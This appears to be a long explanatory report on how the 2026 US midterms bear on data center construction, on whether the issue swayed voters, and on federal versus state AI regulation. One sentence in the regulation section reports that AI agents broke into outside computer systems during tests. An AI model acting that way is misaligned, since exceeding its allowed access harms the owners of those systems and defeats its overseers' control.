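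A governor has the least power over a project that already has all its permits. Thomas puts the capacity under construction nationwide at 56.7 gigawatts (GW) and says it is less exposed to the new governors' plans.

### Four estimates of what is at risk

The most widely quoted estimate is that about 40 percent of planned US data center capacity is in states where the governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. It comes from Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects and sells the data. Thomas, writing for Cleanview the day after the election, counted 158.6 GW in nine such states. *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026), published by Bloomberg, also gives 40 percent, but it uses Cleanview's data and is not an independent estimate.

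Texas has 88.4 GW of the 158.6 GW, more than half. Ohio has 21.9 GW, Georgia has 20.2 GW, and the other six states together have about 28 GW. Without Texas, the national share would fall from 41 percent to about 18 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on what Gina Hinojosa does.

Counts of the states also vary. The Information's *Blue Wave Could Engulf Data Center Industry* counted 12 states, including Maine and New Hampshire, where the winning or leading candidate for governor had called for a pause. The extra states probably add little capacity, since developers have favored much larger markets.

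Doan and colleagues also reported a higher share in Bloomberg, writing that half of proposed AI data center additions could face stricter local scrutiny and pushback. That half includes additions in states such as Pennsylvania, where the governor wants tougher rules but has not promised to stop construction. Scrutiny might mean only another hearing or a higher electricity rate.

Two days before the election, Barkin and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of the industry, analyzed the data center capacity that the firm expected to open in 2028. If a candidate who wanted a pause won in every state where one was running, those states would contain roughly 30 GW of that capacity. If the less restrictive candidate won each race, the total would still be 5.7 GW, mostly because both candidates in Ohio and Oregon supported a pause.

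The lowest figure covers local restrictions alone. In September, SemiAnalysis estimated that only 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW in places with such restrictions faced a delay. Most of the rest was already legally protected or wouldn't need the affected approval until after the restriction expired.

| Estimate | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 158.6 GW (41% of planned capacity) | Projects in nine states whose governor or governor-elect promised or imposed a pause | Thomas |
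| About half of proposed additions | Projects that could face stricter local scrutiny and pushback | Doan and colleagues |
| Roughly 30 GW | Capacity due in 2028 in states where a candidate wanted a pause, if all of them won | Barkin and colleagues |
| 1.5 GW of about 20 GW | Capacity under local restrictions that faced a delay in September | Barkin and colleagues |

### Why these are not forecasts of cancellations

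Developers would have left much of this capacity unbuilt anyway. If 158.6 GW is 41 percent of the total, Cleanview's national list comes to about 387 GW. Running all of it around the clock would use about 3,400 terawatt-hours a year, about four fifths of the electricity the country now uses. SemiAnalysis expected US capacity to grow by 62.2 GW in 2028, and even at that pace the list would take more than six years to build.

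Announcing a project costs little, and a developer that needs one site may ask about several. Requests to AEP Ohio fell by more than half after its special rate made speculative requests expensive. In Texas, developers have asked the grid operator to connect more than five times as much demand as Cleanview counts in the state's planned data centers. The count of projects stopped by a pause will therefore include many that had no financing, customer or power supply.

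Projects already under construction are the most likely to be real and the hardest to stop. Barkin and colleagues found that about three quarters of the 33.8 GW due in 2027 in the 20 largest state markets was under construction by November 1, leaving about 8.5 GW not started. *What the midterm results actually mean for the future of AI* (Minevich, 2026) cites analysts who think 10 to 15 GW "may never come online" by 2027. Unless many of those projects are in smaller markets, some data centers already under construction would also have to fail or fall behind. A lack of power or equipment could cause that, but the election alone probably wouldn't.

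More of the 2028 capacity is at risk because construction had not started on most of it. Texas accounts for nearly 30 percent, or about 18 GW, of the capacity SemiAnalysis expected that year. The firm worried most about a freeze on environmental permits there lasting eight months or more from September. But Abbott ended his freeze after about eight weeks, before the grid operator published its report. Permitting resumed in mid-November, giving developers roughly nine weeks to obtain permits before Hinojosa takes office on January 19.

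If Hinojosa then halted approvals until the regular legislative session ends on May 31, the new freeze would last about 19 weeks, or about 32 weeks if she extended it until new laws take effect on September 1. The longer halt could use up much of the spare time in a company's schedule if it wants to open a data center in early 2028, while a company that gets its permits in December might lose none. A project that misses its deadline could lose its customer to another site, so some delays would turn into cancellations.

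If the share of capacity that SemiAnalysis found facing local delays also applied to Cleanview's 158.6 GW, about 12 GW would be delayed. Statewide halts cover more types of permits than local ones, so the share could be higher. But even three times that amount would be less than a quarter of the capacity in those nine states.

### Where the projects could go

Cleanview counts another 69.2 GW in states where the winning candidate wants to change tax breaks or other rules but not pause construction. That leaves about 159 GW, or 41 percent of the national total, in the rest of the country, including states that elected no governor in 2026. Virginia and Mississippi, two of the larger markets for new capacity, held no state elections in November. Developers that can't build in Ohio or Texas can consider many other states.

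However, moving a project to another state takes time. The developer needs new land and a new grid connection, and may have to apply for permits again. A company that has already ordered turbines or transformers can move them, but it loses its place in the utility's queue. The new site may also be in a county with its own moratorium.

Moving a project a short distance can be easier, because a city's ban generally ends at the city limits and the next township may have no zoning. A developer could also ask a friendlier city to annex its land. A rule against constructing data centers might not cover refitting an old warehouse, depending on the rule's wording, but an old warehouse rarely has the power supply that a 250 MW campus needs.

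Flexible power use could make more sites practical. Minevich cites a Duke University estimate that the existing US grid could supply about 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their consumption by 0.25 percent over the year, equivalent to about 22 hours at full power. That is more than SemiAnalysis expected the country to add in 2028. The estimate covers the grid as a whole, so a particular site could still need new lines. A developer would benefit only if the data center had backup power or its customers could tolerate the interruptions.

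Many companies will probably try to satisfy the new governors before relocating. Barkin and colleagues were much less concerned about candidates who only wanted to impose conditions, because a developer can pay for grid upgrades or change its cooling system and keep building. Amazon and Google had already begun dropping nondisclosure agreements, and some developers were offering credits on household electricity bills. These changes cost money, but a year's delay could easily cost a developer more.

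### The stock market fall of November 5

Two days after the election, the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 6.4 percent. The broader S&P 500 fell more than 4 percent, and the losses came to $2.3 trillion. Stock and Thornton attributed the fall to investors expecting tighter regulation.

The election probably contributed to the $2.3 trillion loss, but local bans and state pauses can't explain a loss that large by themselves. It was more than three times what the five biggest builders expected to spend on US data centers in 2026. Even if governors delayed a tenth of a year's spending, the companies would keep the money and could spend it later or elsewhere. They would lose some profit, but far less than $2.3 trillion unless the delays lasted for many years.

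Investors may also have been reacting to the new Congress, which could regulate AI products as well as data centers. Share prices were already high, with the S&P 500 having more than doubled in the four years before the fall, so any bad news would have hurt them more. The timing also slightly weakens the election explanation, because CNN had projected Hinojosa's win by Wednesday, November 4, and shares didn't fall until Thursday. The fall on November 5 is reasonable evidence that investors took the political risk seriously, but it doesn't measure how much construction will stop.

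### The December votes

On December 1, the data center side won two victories in Clarksville, Arkansas. In one, voters let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center that Serverfarm is building there, as Platt reported in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026).

The city council had approved the bonds in July, and residents then collected 425 signatures on each of two petitions to force a vote. One question covered up to $50 billion for equipment and improvements, and the other up to $5 billion for land. With this type of bond, the company normally repays the lenders and the city owes them nothing. The city usually holds title to the property and leases it to the company, which makes an agreed payment instead of ordinary property tax. The vote was therefore largely about the terms Serverfarm would get, and McCauley notes that it did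 not directly decide whether the data center would be built.

The $55 billion limit is more than eight times the project's reported cost. Most of it is for equipment, so the city may have set it high enough to cover the expensive computers that tenants will install and later replace.

The two results bring the number of local data center measures decided in 2026 to 49, of which the industry has won three. The third win was in Harwood, North Dakota. In both towns, construction had started before the vote, and some residents may have seen little point in fighting the project, though an early start didn't help the industry in Trenton.

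As of December 5, two more votes are still to come. One is in Hollis, Maine, which will decide on a 180-day moratorium on December 8. The select board tightened the original proposal by lowering the minimum size it covers from 25,000 square feet to 2,500, about the size of a large house.

On December 15, Mandan, North Dakota, will vote on a ban on data centers that use 25 MW or more. More than 700 residents signed the petition, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026). They were responding to Stark Power's $3.4 billion project, which would have its own natural gas plant. At an open house in August, residents worried about constant noise, infrastructure costs and how close the site was to schools, as Achterling reported in *Residents voice concerns over Mandan data center during town hall* (2026).

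Mandan's ban is designed to be hard to avoid. It adds up the power use of multiple data centers, so a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting a large project into smaller ones. It also covers land outside the city that Mandan controls, which makes it harder to escape the ban by moving a project a short distance. Unlike Prologis in Trenton, Stark Power has not started construction and still needs the city's approval, so if voters pass the ban, it will have a much weaker claim that it already has a right to build.

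### What happens in January

Hinojosa will need Republican votes to write her conditions into law, because Republicans hold the Texas Senate 19 to 12. A halt gives her leverage, since the industry will want lawmakers to agree on rules quickly. But legislators who dislike the halt could refuse to act and let her take the blame for lost investment.

Acton had not said before the election whether she would impose her conditional moratorium in Ohio by executive order. An order looks like a more realistic first step than legislation because the legislature is Republican, but it would leave the tax exemption in the law.

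Keisha Lance Bottoms may have an easier time in Georgia because her party also won control of the Public Service Commission and appeared to have flipped the state House, according to Thomas. Newly elected governors in Michigan and New Mexico also campaigned on stopping or pausing construction, while the governors of New York and Oregon promised to extend their existing halts.

States without a promised halt will also take up the issue. Iowa's legislators will have to decide the state's role in regulating data centers during their 2027 session, according to News From The States' *Data center policy a ‘ubiquitous’ and ‘pressing’ issue for state lawmakers* (2026). Most of the new governors promised to halt construction only until their states had written new rules, so the length of the delay will depend largely on how fast legislators can agree on them.

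## Did data centers or AI decide the election?

Data centers probably won Democrats some votes in November 2026, but too few to explain the size of their victory. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argued that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. Rasmussen Reports claimed a "huge impact" on the midterms, but the survey it published with that claim only measured how many voters would oppose a data center nearby. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Results like the recall of three commissioners in Piqua, Ohio, support that exception, so the disagreement is about Congress and the governorships.

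### What pollsters asked

In NBC News' exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial" (23 percent) or "major" (33 percent) factor in their vote for Congress, according to Lundry. About one in four voters in the Associated Press's election survey, the AP Voter Poll, considered AI data centers "crucial". *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters in CBS News' exit polls.

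The AP and the television networks seem to have reported on the same survey, so these results are best treated as a single piece of evidence. The results agree very closely, and the sample sizes nearly match. PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the AP's survey covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, and ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) shows almost exactly the same number of respondents.

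Few voters, however, named AI or data centers when polls asked for the single most important issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected two such polls a few days before the vote. In a New York Times/Siena poll, voters could name any issue as the most important in deciding their vote, and fewer than 0.5 percent named AI or data centers, which tied for 19th place. The share was higher in battleground states but still below 1 percent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent picked AI as "the most important problem facing the US today". In NBC's October poll, 3 percent also named AI as the most important issue facing the country, Reason reported.

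| Survey | What it asked | Share choosing AI or data centers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | Whether they were a factor in the vote for Congress | 56% (23% crucial, 33% major) | Lundry |
| AP Voter Poll | How important they were to the vote | About 25% crucial | Lundry |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% | Reason |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% | Hashim and colleagues |
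| TrueDot.ai, October | Most important issue in the vote | 3% | Lundry |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue in deciding the vote (free choice) | Under 0.5% | Hashim and colleagues |

The high and low figures can both be right, because a voter can rate many issues as major but can name only one as the most important. The economy shows the same gap. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters told the Pew Research Center before the election that the economy was very important to their vote. In the Times/Siena poll, only 22 percent named it as their top issue, though it still ranked first.

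The AP Voter Poll used both kinds of question. When asked for the single most important issue facing the country, about four in ten voters chose the economy and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). That left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, even though one in four had called data centers crucial.

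Still, data centers ranked fairly low however pollsters asked the question. In the NBC exit poll, 90 percent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89 percent said the same of the cost of living. The war with Iran (74 percent) and immigration enforcement (73 percent) also ranked well above data centers.

The free-choice question may undercount data centers a little, because someone angry that a data center had raised their electric bill might well have answered "the cost of living". Three percent is also a lot for an issue that almost nobody would have named in 2024. In the Times/Siena battleground poll, AI ranked above crime, gun policy and racism.

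### How wording changed the answer

The exit poll's 56 percent probably overstates how many votes data centers influenced. In an experiment just before the election, the polling firm TrueDot.ai randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two groups. It asked the first group how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It asked the second group whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and then asked only those who said yes how much. In the second group, 33 percent said data centers had influenced them.

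The 24-point gap is far too large to be chance, since random variation between two groups of that size would rarely exceed about four points. Lundry attributes the gap to many people saying an issue mattered somewhat when asked how much it mattered, but saying it didn't matter when given that option.

OpenAI paid for the survey and, as a company that builds data centers, would prefer a low number. That doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, because both came from the same sample. NBC's figure is very close to the one TrueDot got by asking directly, so it would probably have fallen too if NBC had first let voters say no.

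Even the 33 percent figure does not measure how many votes data centers changed. A lifelong Democrat who disliked data centers could honestly say the issue had influenced her, even if she would have voted for the Democrat anyway.

### Why most opponents voted for Democrats

CBS News wrote that opposition to data centers helped Democratic candidates, because most voters who opposed the centers chose Democrats. In Ohio, voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Sherrod Brown for the Senate (CBS News, 2026).

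But most opponents of data centers would have voted for Democrats even if nobody had cared about the issue, because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. In ABC's data, the electorate was 34 percent Democrats, 33 percent independents and 33 percent Republicans. Democratic House candidates won 98 percent of Democrats, 56 percent of independents and 6 percent of Republicans.

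Suppose that within each of these groups, opponents of data centers voted like everyone else. Of every 1,000 voters, about 758 would be opponents: 296 Democrats, 257 independents and 205 Republicans. About 446 of those opponents, or 59 percent, would vote for the Democrat, compared with 38 percent of the other 242 voters. So a gap of about 21 points would appear even if data centers changed no votes.

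This doesn't rule out an effect from data centers. To show one, the networks would need to find that independents who opposed data centers voted more Democratic than other independents with similar views of Trump and the economy.

Among Republicans, 62 percent opposed a local data center, but only 6 percent voted for a Democrat. Even if all of those who voted for a Democrat opposed a local data center, at least nine in ten Republican opponents didn't vote for a Democrat.

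Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) has the same problem. In it, four survey researchers suggest that the Democratic sweep and the rejection of data centers are related. They cite their August survey of 1,000 adults, which found that majorities of both parties opposed local construction. A view that both parties share is a weak explanation for why one of them won. The headline is also stronger than the researchers' conclusion, which is that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their losses.

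### The 21-point advantage

A better measure would be which party voters preferred on the issue. Hart Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed voters in battleground districts after the election and found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers. Neither party had been ahead in August. The same voters said, by 56 to 20 percent, that Trump and Republicans had put data centers ahead of the American people, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026).

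Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, published the results in a memo. It has a stake in them because it backs Democrats and had already advised the party to campaign on the issue, as Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026) reported in August.

If the 21 points are accurate, they are good evidence that Democrats won the argument over data centers, but weaker evidence that they gained votes from it. People who have decided to vote for a party tend to prefer it on most issues, including ones they didn't think about much before the campaign. Democrats also heavily outspent Republicans on ads about data centers, so many voters had heard mainly one side.

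The timing also weakens the case that data centers decided the election. Democrats already led by 49 to 43 percent in June, when Hart surveyed 51 competitive House districts for Climate Power and three other environmental groups (Garin and Campbell 2026, *Building Energy Affordability into Campaigns' Messaging*). If neither party had an advantage on data centers in August, the issue can't have produced that June lead, though it could have widened it in the fall.

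Democrats may have had an advantage on data centers earlier in the year. In February, 48 percent of voters trusted Democrats in Congress to protect communities from the harms of data centers, and 43 percent trusted Republicans, according to Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026). But a different pollster conducted the August survey and seems to have asked a different question, so comparing the two can't show whether the Democrats' advantage had disappeared by then.

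### Newsweek's defeated incumbents

Newsweek concluded from its ratings of members of Congress that those most in favor of speeding up AI were the most likely to lose. The day after the election, it counted 13 AI "boosters" among the 15 House Republicans who had lost.

Boosters were probably common among the Republicans who kept their seats too. Newsweek's article doesn't give the share of boosters, but Republicans' average score on data centers was on the booster side of the scale. If 80 percent of House Republicans were boosters, picking 15 at random would yield 13 or more boosters about two times in five. If only half were, that would happen fewer than 1 time in 200, and the result would be striking.

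The useful comparison is between boosters and skeptics in equally competitive districts. The share of boosters among Republicans who survived wouldn't settle the matter, because most survivors didn't represent competitive districts, while most Republicans who lost did. Brian Fitzpatrick, one of the 13, held a suburban Pennsylvania seat that Democrats had tried to win for years.

The count was also incomplete. Hashim wrote the same morning that Democrats might end up with as many as 261 House seats, 46 more than they won in 2024. Some of those gains were in open seats, but many more than 15 Republican incumbents may have lost.

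Newsweek says that "two of the five" defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40 percent. The 60 percent may include Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom Newsweek mentions as a third case because the AI industry donated to her, not because of her score.

Of the two boosters Newsweek names, Jon Husted of Ohio and Ashley Hinson of Iowa, only Husted was a senator. A photo caption in Scripps News' *Cost of living, corruption top issues and voters deeply unhappy with Trump* (2026) identifies Hinson as a House member running for the Senate. The sitting Republican senators who lost included Husted, Graham, Susan Collins of Maine and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Adding Hinson makes five, which is probably how Newsweek reached its total. Without her, only one of the four had a booster score, so the Senate results don't support the claim.

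### Did the ads work?

Dave Vorland compared ad data with the election results and found that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason's Christian Britschgi, who thinks this was a data center election, called Vorland's finding the only evidence against that view.

Campaigns don't run ads at random, though. Most ads run in close races, because a Democrat in a safe district has little need to advertise. Suppose 50 Democrats in safe districts never mention data centers and get 65 percent of the vote. Another 50, in close districts, run ads about data centers that raise their vote from 49.5 percent to 50.5 percent. The ads win all 50 close races, yet the candidates who ran them have a vote share 14.5 points lower than those who didn't.

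Democrats used the issue in competitive races. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress and governor with ads about holding technology companies accountable, including some of the most competitive races. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's campaign arm for House races, mentioned AI and data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battlegrounds.

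Vorland's comparison would be more informative if it measured each Democrat against the party's usual vote in the same place. Targeting could still distort the results, because Republicans also spend heavily in close races, which may keep Democrats' gains there smaller than in districts neither party targets.

Britschgi also argues that Democrats found it hard to stand out by attacking data centers because many Republicans had turned against them too by November. This fits the governor's race in Ohio, where both candidates promised conditional halts, and the late changes of position by Greg Abbott and Ken Paxton in Texas. But it helps Britschgi's case less than he suggests, because voters can care a great deal about an issue and still have no reason to choose between candidates who agree on it. The issue would then have changed what the parties promised more than which party won.

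It's also possible that the ads weren't very persuasive. Shortly before the election, campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centers were performing poorly. The money spent on those ads also couldn't be used for ads about grocery prices, which might have worked better.

Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of big technology companies, thinks the amount of advertising is itself evidence. Only two Democratic ads mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The group argues that campaigns test their messages before paying to air them, so more than 130 campaigns must have found that this one worked. In a memo that also used AdImpact's data, Climate Power counted $311 million of ads that mentioned AI data centers in 137 races. That is less than the $380 million ABC reported, probably because it covers fewer races.

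But the 130 campaigns were not independent tests of the issue, because many hire the same consultants, and the party committee and groups like Climate Power were sending them similar advice. Good test results show only that an ad moved some viewers in a trial with no opponent responding. The spending is strong evidence that Democratic strategists believed the issue would win votes, and moderate evidence that they were right.

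### Prices and corruption

Data centers may have mattered more as an example of other problems than as an issue of their own. Hashim and colleagues wrote before the election that AI seemed to add to worries about corruption, lost jobs and electricity bills, and so played "a small but meaningful role" in people's decisions. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) came to much the same view afterward in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*. Lundry calls 2026 an "affordability election" in which data centers were the part that voters could see. Unlike grocery prices, data centers are also something a town can vote down.

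Many voters did connect data centers with higher energy bills. In the Hart poll, voters blamed AI data centers most for higher energy prices, ahead of oil and gas companies and Trump. When TrueDot asked about worries over data centers, higher electricity bills came first at 23 percent, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15 percent each. In University of Houston polling, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their own bill.

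Whether those voters were right matters more for policy than for explaining the election, because a mistaken belief about a bill can influence someone's vote as much as a correct one.

The link to corruption is also plausible. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that the election was "about costs and corruption". He said voters saw companies get tax breaks to build data centers while their own utility costs went up, and concluded that the companies had worked the system. In the TrueDot survey, 28 percent said politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23 percent said the data centers themselves had.

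But not every vote about prices or corruption was about data centers. Most voters in the AP poll were concerned about the cost of gas and groceries, which data centers barely affect. When TrueDot asked what Washington should put first in 2027, 38 percent chose the economy, 27 percent grocery costs and 10 percent data centers.

Democrats had other examples of favoritism. Tech Oversight's list includes technology companies' large donations to Trump's inauguration and to the new White House ballroom. Without data centers, Democrats could have used those donations to make much the same argument, and voters would still have been paying more for food and fuel. Most voters also appeared "exhausted and exasperated" by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026).

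Data centers probably added a local, believable example to general complaints about prices. This could have won over some voters who had stopped listening to those complaints. It is hard to say how many, because they would tell a pollster they had voted on the cost of living.

### How many votes it would take

Brad Carson, who leads the AI safety group Public First, argues that a small number of voters who care intensely about an issue can still decide an election. Hashim and colleagues point to the similar cases of abortion and gun safety, which have never been top-five issues for most voters but have loyal single-issue supporters.

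The argument is sound for very close races, which almost any issue could decide. On the morning after the election, only dozens of votes separated the candidates in Mississippi's Senate race.

Ohio's Senate race was less close, with Brown beating Husted by 5.3 points. Each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so data centers would have had to move about 2.7 percent of voters from Husted to Brown to decide the result. If 3 percent of Ohioans considered data centers their top issue, nearly all of them would have to be people who would otherwise have voted for Husted, which isn't believable.

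But voters with other priorities could also have switched. If data centers influenced a third of Ohio's voters, as in TrueDot's national survey, about one in 12 of those voters would have had to change sides. That seems high, though not impossible, in a state where Brown ran ads all summer about data centers, which Husted had helped recruit.

By the morning after the election, ABC had projected 54 Senate seats for Democrats, who needed 51 for a majority. They would still have had a majority if they had lost Ohio, South Carolina and Texas, three of the states where candidates argued most about data centers. In the House, 261 seats would give Democrats 43 more than they needed for a majority. Data centers could have decided control of the House only by changing the result in dozens of districts, including many where neither candidate emphasized them.

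### What study would settle it

In the most useful study, researchers would have interviewed the same voters at least twice, first in early 2025, before most people had an opinion on data centers, and again after the election. They could then have compared voters who started with the same party, view of Trump and worries about money, but who came to differ on data centers. If those who turned against data centers were more likely to move toward the Democrats, the issue probably had an effect. Interviewing voters only once doesn't show whether they chose a party because of its position on data centers or adopted the position of a party they had already chosen.

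Even repeated interviews could miss something that changed both opinions at once, such as a local news story about a corrupt deal. An experiment with ads would avoid that problem. Before the next election, a campaign could randomly assign similar areas to see ads about data centers, the same amount of advertising about grocery prices, or neither. Comparing the official vote counts would show whether the data center ads won votes, and whether they won more than the grocery ads. Such experiments are rare mainly because a campaign would have to leave some areas without ads in a race it wanted to win.

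It is too late to run that experiment for 2026, but researchers could still compare precincts in towns that learned of a proposed data center a few months before the election with precincts in towns that learned of one a few months after. If the two groups had voted alike in the past, a larger swing to Democrats in the first group would suggest that the proposals affected the vote. This would measure only the effect of nearby projects, leaving out the many voters who disliked data centers they had only read about.

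Research on climate change as an election issue suggests how precise an answer to expect. Guided Civic Revival's *Climate change did not cost Democrats the 2024 election* was written by a member of a research group that estimated the issue's effect on the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. The group found that climate change helped Democrats both times, probably more in 2020, but could not estimate precisely by how much. A good study of data centers in 2026 might well find, similarly, that the issue helped Democrats by somewhere between a negligible amount and a couple of percentage points.

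## Who should regulate AI: Congress or the states?

The 41 local measures dealt with land, buildings, power and water, and none set rules for AI models, the software that runs inside data centers. But Fortune reported on election day that the midterms could bring a long dispute over federal AI rules to a decisive point, since they would decide which party controlled Congress.

Rules for AI models and rules for data centers address different problems. A model-safety law might require a company to test whether its newest model can help someone make a biological weapon, but it wouldn't reduce noise from a data center or protect farmland. Trenton's 25 MW limit doesn't stop anyone from training a dangerous model in another town. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the technology journalist Casey Newton warned after the election that regulating AI is harder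 than banning data centers, because AI companies can move the data centers to other states or countries.

A vote against a data center is weak evidence that the voter wants a model-safety law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says that voters seem to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy and cites the NBC exit poll, but that poll asked about AI and data centers together. Polls about AI itself are better evidence. In a September poll, 60 percent wanted the country to slow AI development to make it safe, even if China got ahead, according to *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Even that result doesn't show which law Congress should pass, or whether states should be free to pass stricter ones.

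### From a 99–1 vote to a voluntary accord

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators tied their version of the ban to federal broadband money, because Senate rules limit this kind of bill to taxes and spending. Seventeen Republican governors objected that the ban would take away their states' power to protect residents. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

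Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests, since Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the effort to pass it, voted against it once he knew he had lost. The ban also offered no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. Some of the 99 senators who voted against it might accept preemption in a law that included such rules.

In December 2025, President Trump tried instead to block state AI laws through an executive order. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override the states. The order said the draft should mostly leave alone state rules on child safety and data centers, so the plan would not have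 overturned a vote like Trenton's.

The White House has also pressured state legislators directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, sponsored a bill on frontier models that died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator and will join the Senate.

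The argument became more urgent in September 2026, when AI companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI agreed and paused training of its most capable models. Trump called the safety warnings a "hoax" but signed an accord with the industry's leaders on September 29, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) recount in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

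Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), companies promise to run their own safeguards, hire outside auditors and have their boards oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and creates no regulator, but it leaves room for later legislation. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated language that was included in the accord, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

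An accord drafted by the industry can take effect faster than a law, though it also invites suspicion. A White House task force has told the leading developers to hire their auditors by December 31, three months after the signing. Reuters reported that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know everything the auditors should check. If a company breaks its promise, nobody has the power under the accord to fine it or stop a release.

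### Ceilings and floors

A federal AI law could set the strictest rules states may impose (a ceiling) or a minimum that states may exceed (a floor). For example, California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, gives the largest developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. If Congress adopted the 15-day deadline, New York could keep its shorter one under a floor but not under a ceiling.

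The case for a single national standard is that a company usually offers the same model in every state, so a strict law in one large state can change the product for everyone, including people who never voted for the legislators who passed it. Matt Schruers leads the industry's side as head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. The industry has so far lost in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Leading the Future's super PACs were set up to support the same cause.

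The burden of a patchwork of state laws depends on what the laws require. A company can satisfy both California and New York by reporting every incident within 72 hours, so Congress has little reason to override either state's rule. It would have a much stronger reason if twenty states each demanded their own audit of the same model, or if two states' rules contradicted each other.

Supporters of a floor point out that most states have no frontier AI law, so a federal minimum would protect people there without weakening existing state laws. The federal minimum wage works this way, and about 30 states set a higher one. A floor also lets states respond if Congress falls behind the technology. But it would add federal rules for companies without removing the state ones, so they have little reason to support it.

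Few people want states to regulate frontier models alone forever. State law is mostly a fallback in case Congress can't agree. It lets one legislature try an idea on a small scale, and other states can then copy or avoid it. But a state can't see classified intelligence about what a model might do in the hands of a foreign government, and it can't negotiate with China.

Trump and several of his allies want little regulation from anyone. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, told company leaders in September that if their unreleased models scared them, they should slow down without asking for a law. He suspected them of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies can afford and new competitors can't. Vice President JD Vance similarly said that a company that thinks it is building Frankenstein should stop.

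The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic and OpenAI could meet an expensive testing requirement more easily than a startup could. But Sacks's advice works only if the companies trust each other. A developer that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful company that releases the dangerous model anyway. A law could bind all of them, at least in the United States. Barack Obama wrote the same week that voluntary standards from a handful of technology companies wouldn't be enough.

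### What the leading bills would require

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An expiry date is sensible because it would force Congress to revisit the subject. But three years is a long time in AI, nearly as long as the time between the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the release of the draft.

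On July 23, the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the proposed Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It would require frontier developers to publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and how the company tested it. Developers would also have to manage risks under a written plan, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents, with requirements that vary by developer size. In their summary, the sponsors promise uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

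Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, 16 days after the election. The revised bill would no longer preempt stronger state laws, and it would let the government block dangerous models. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

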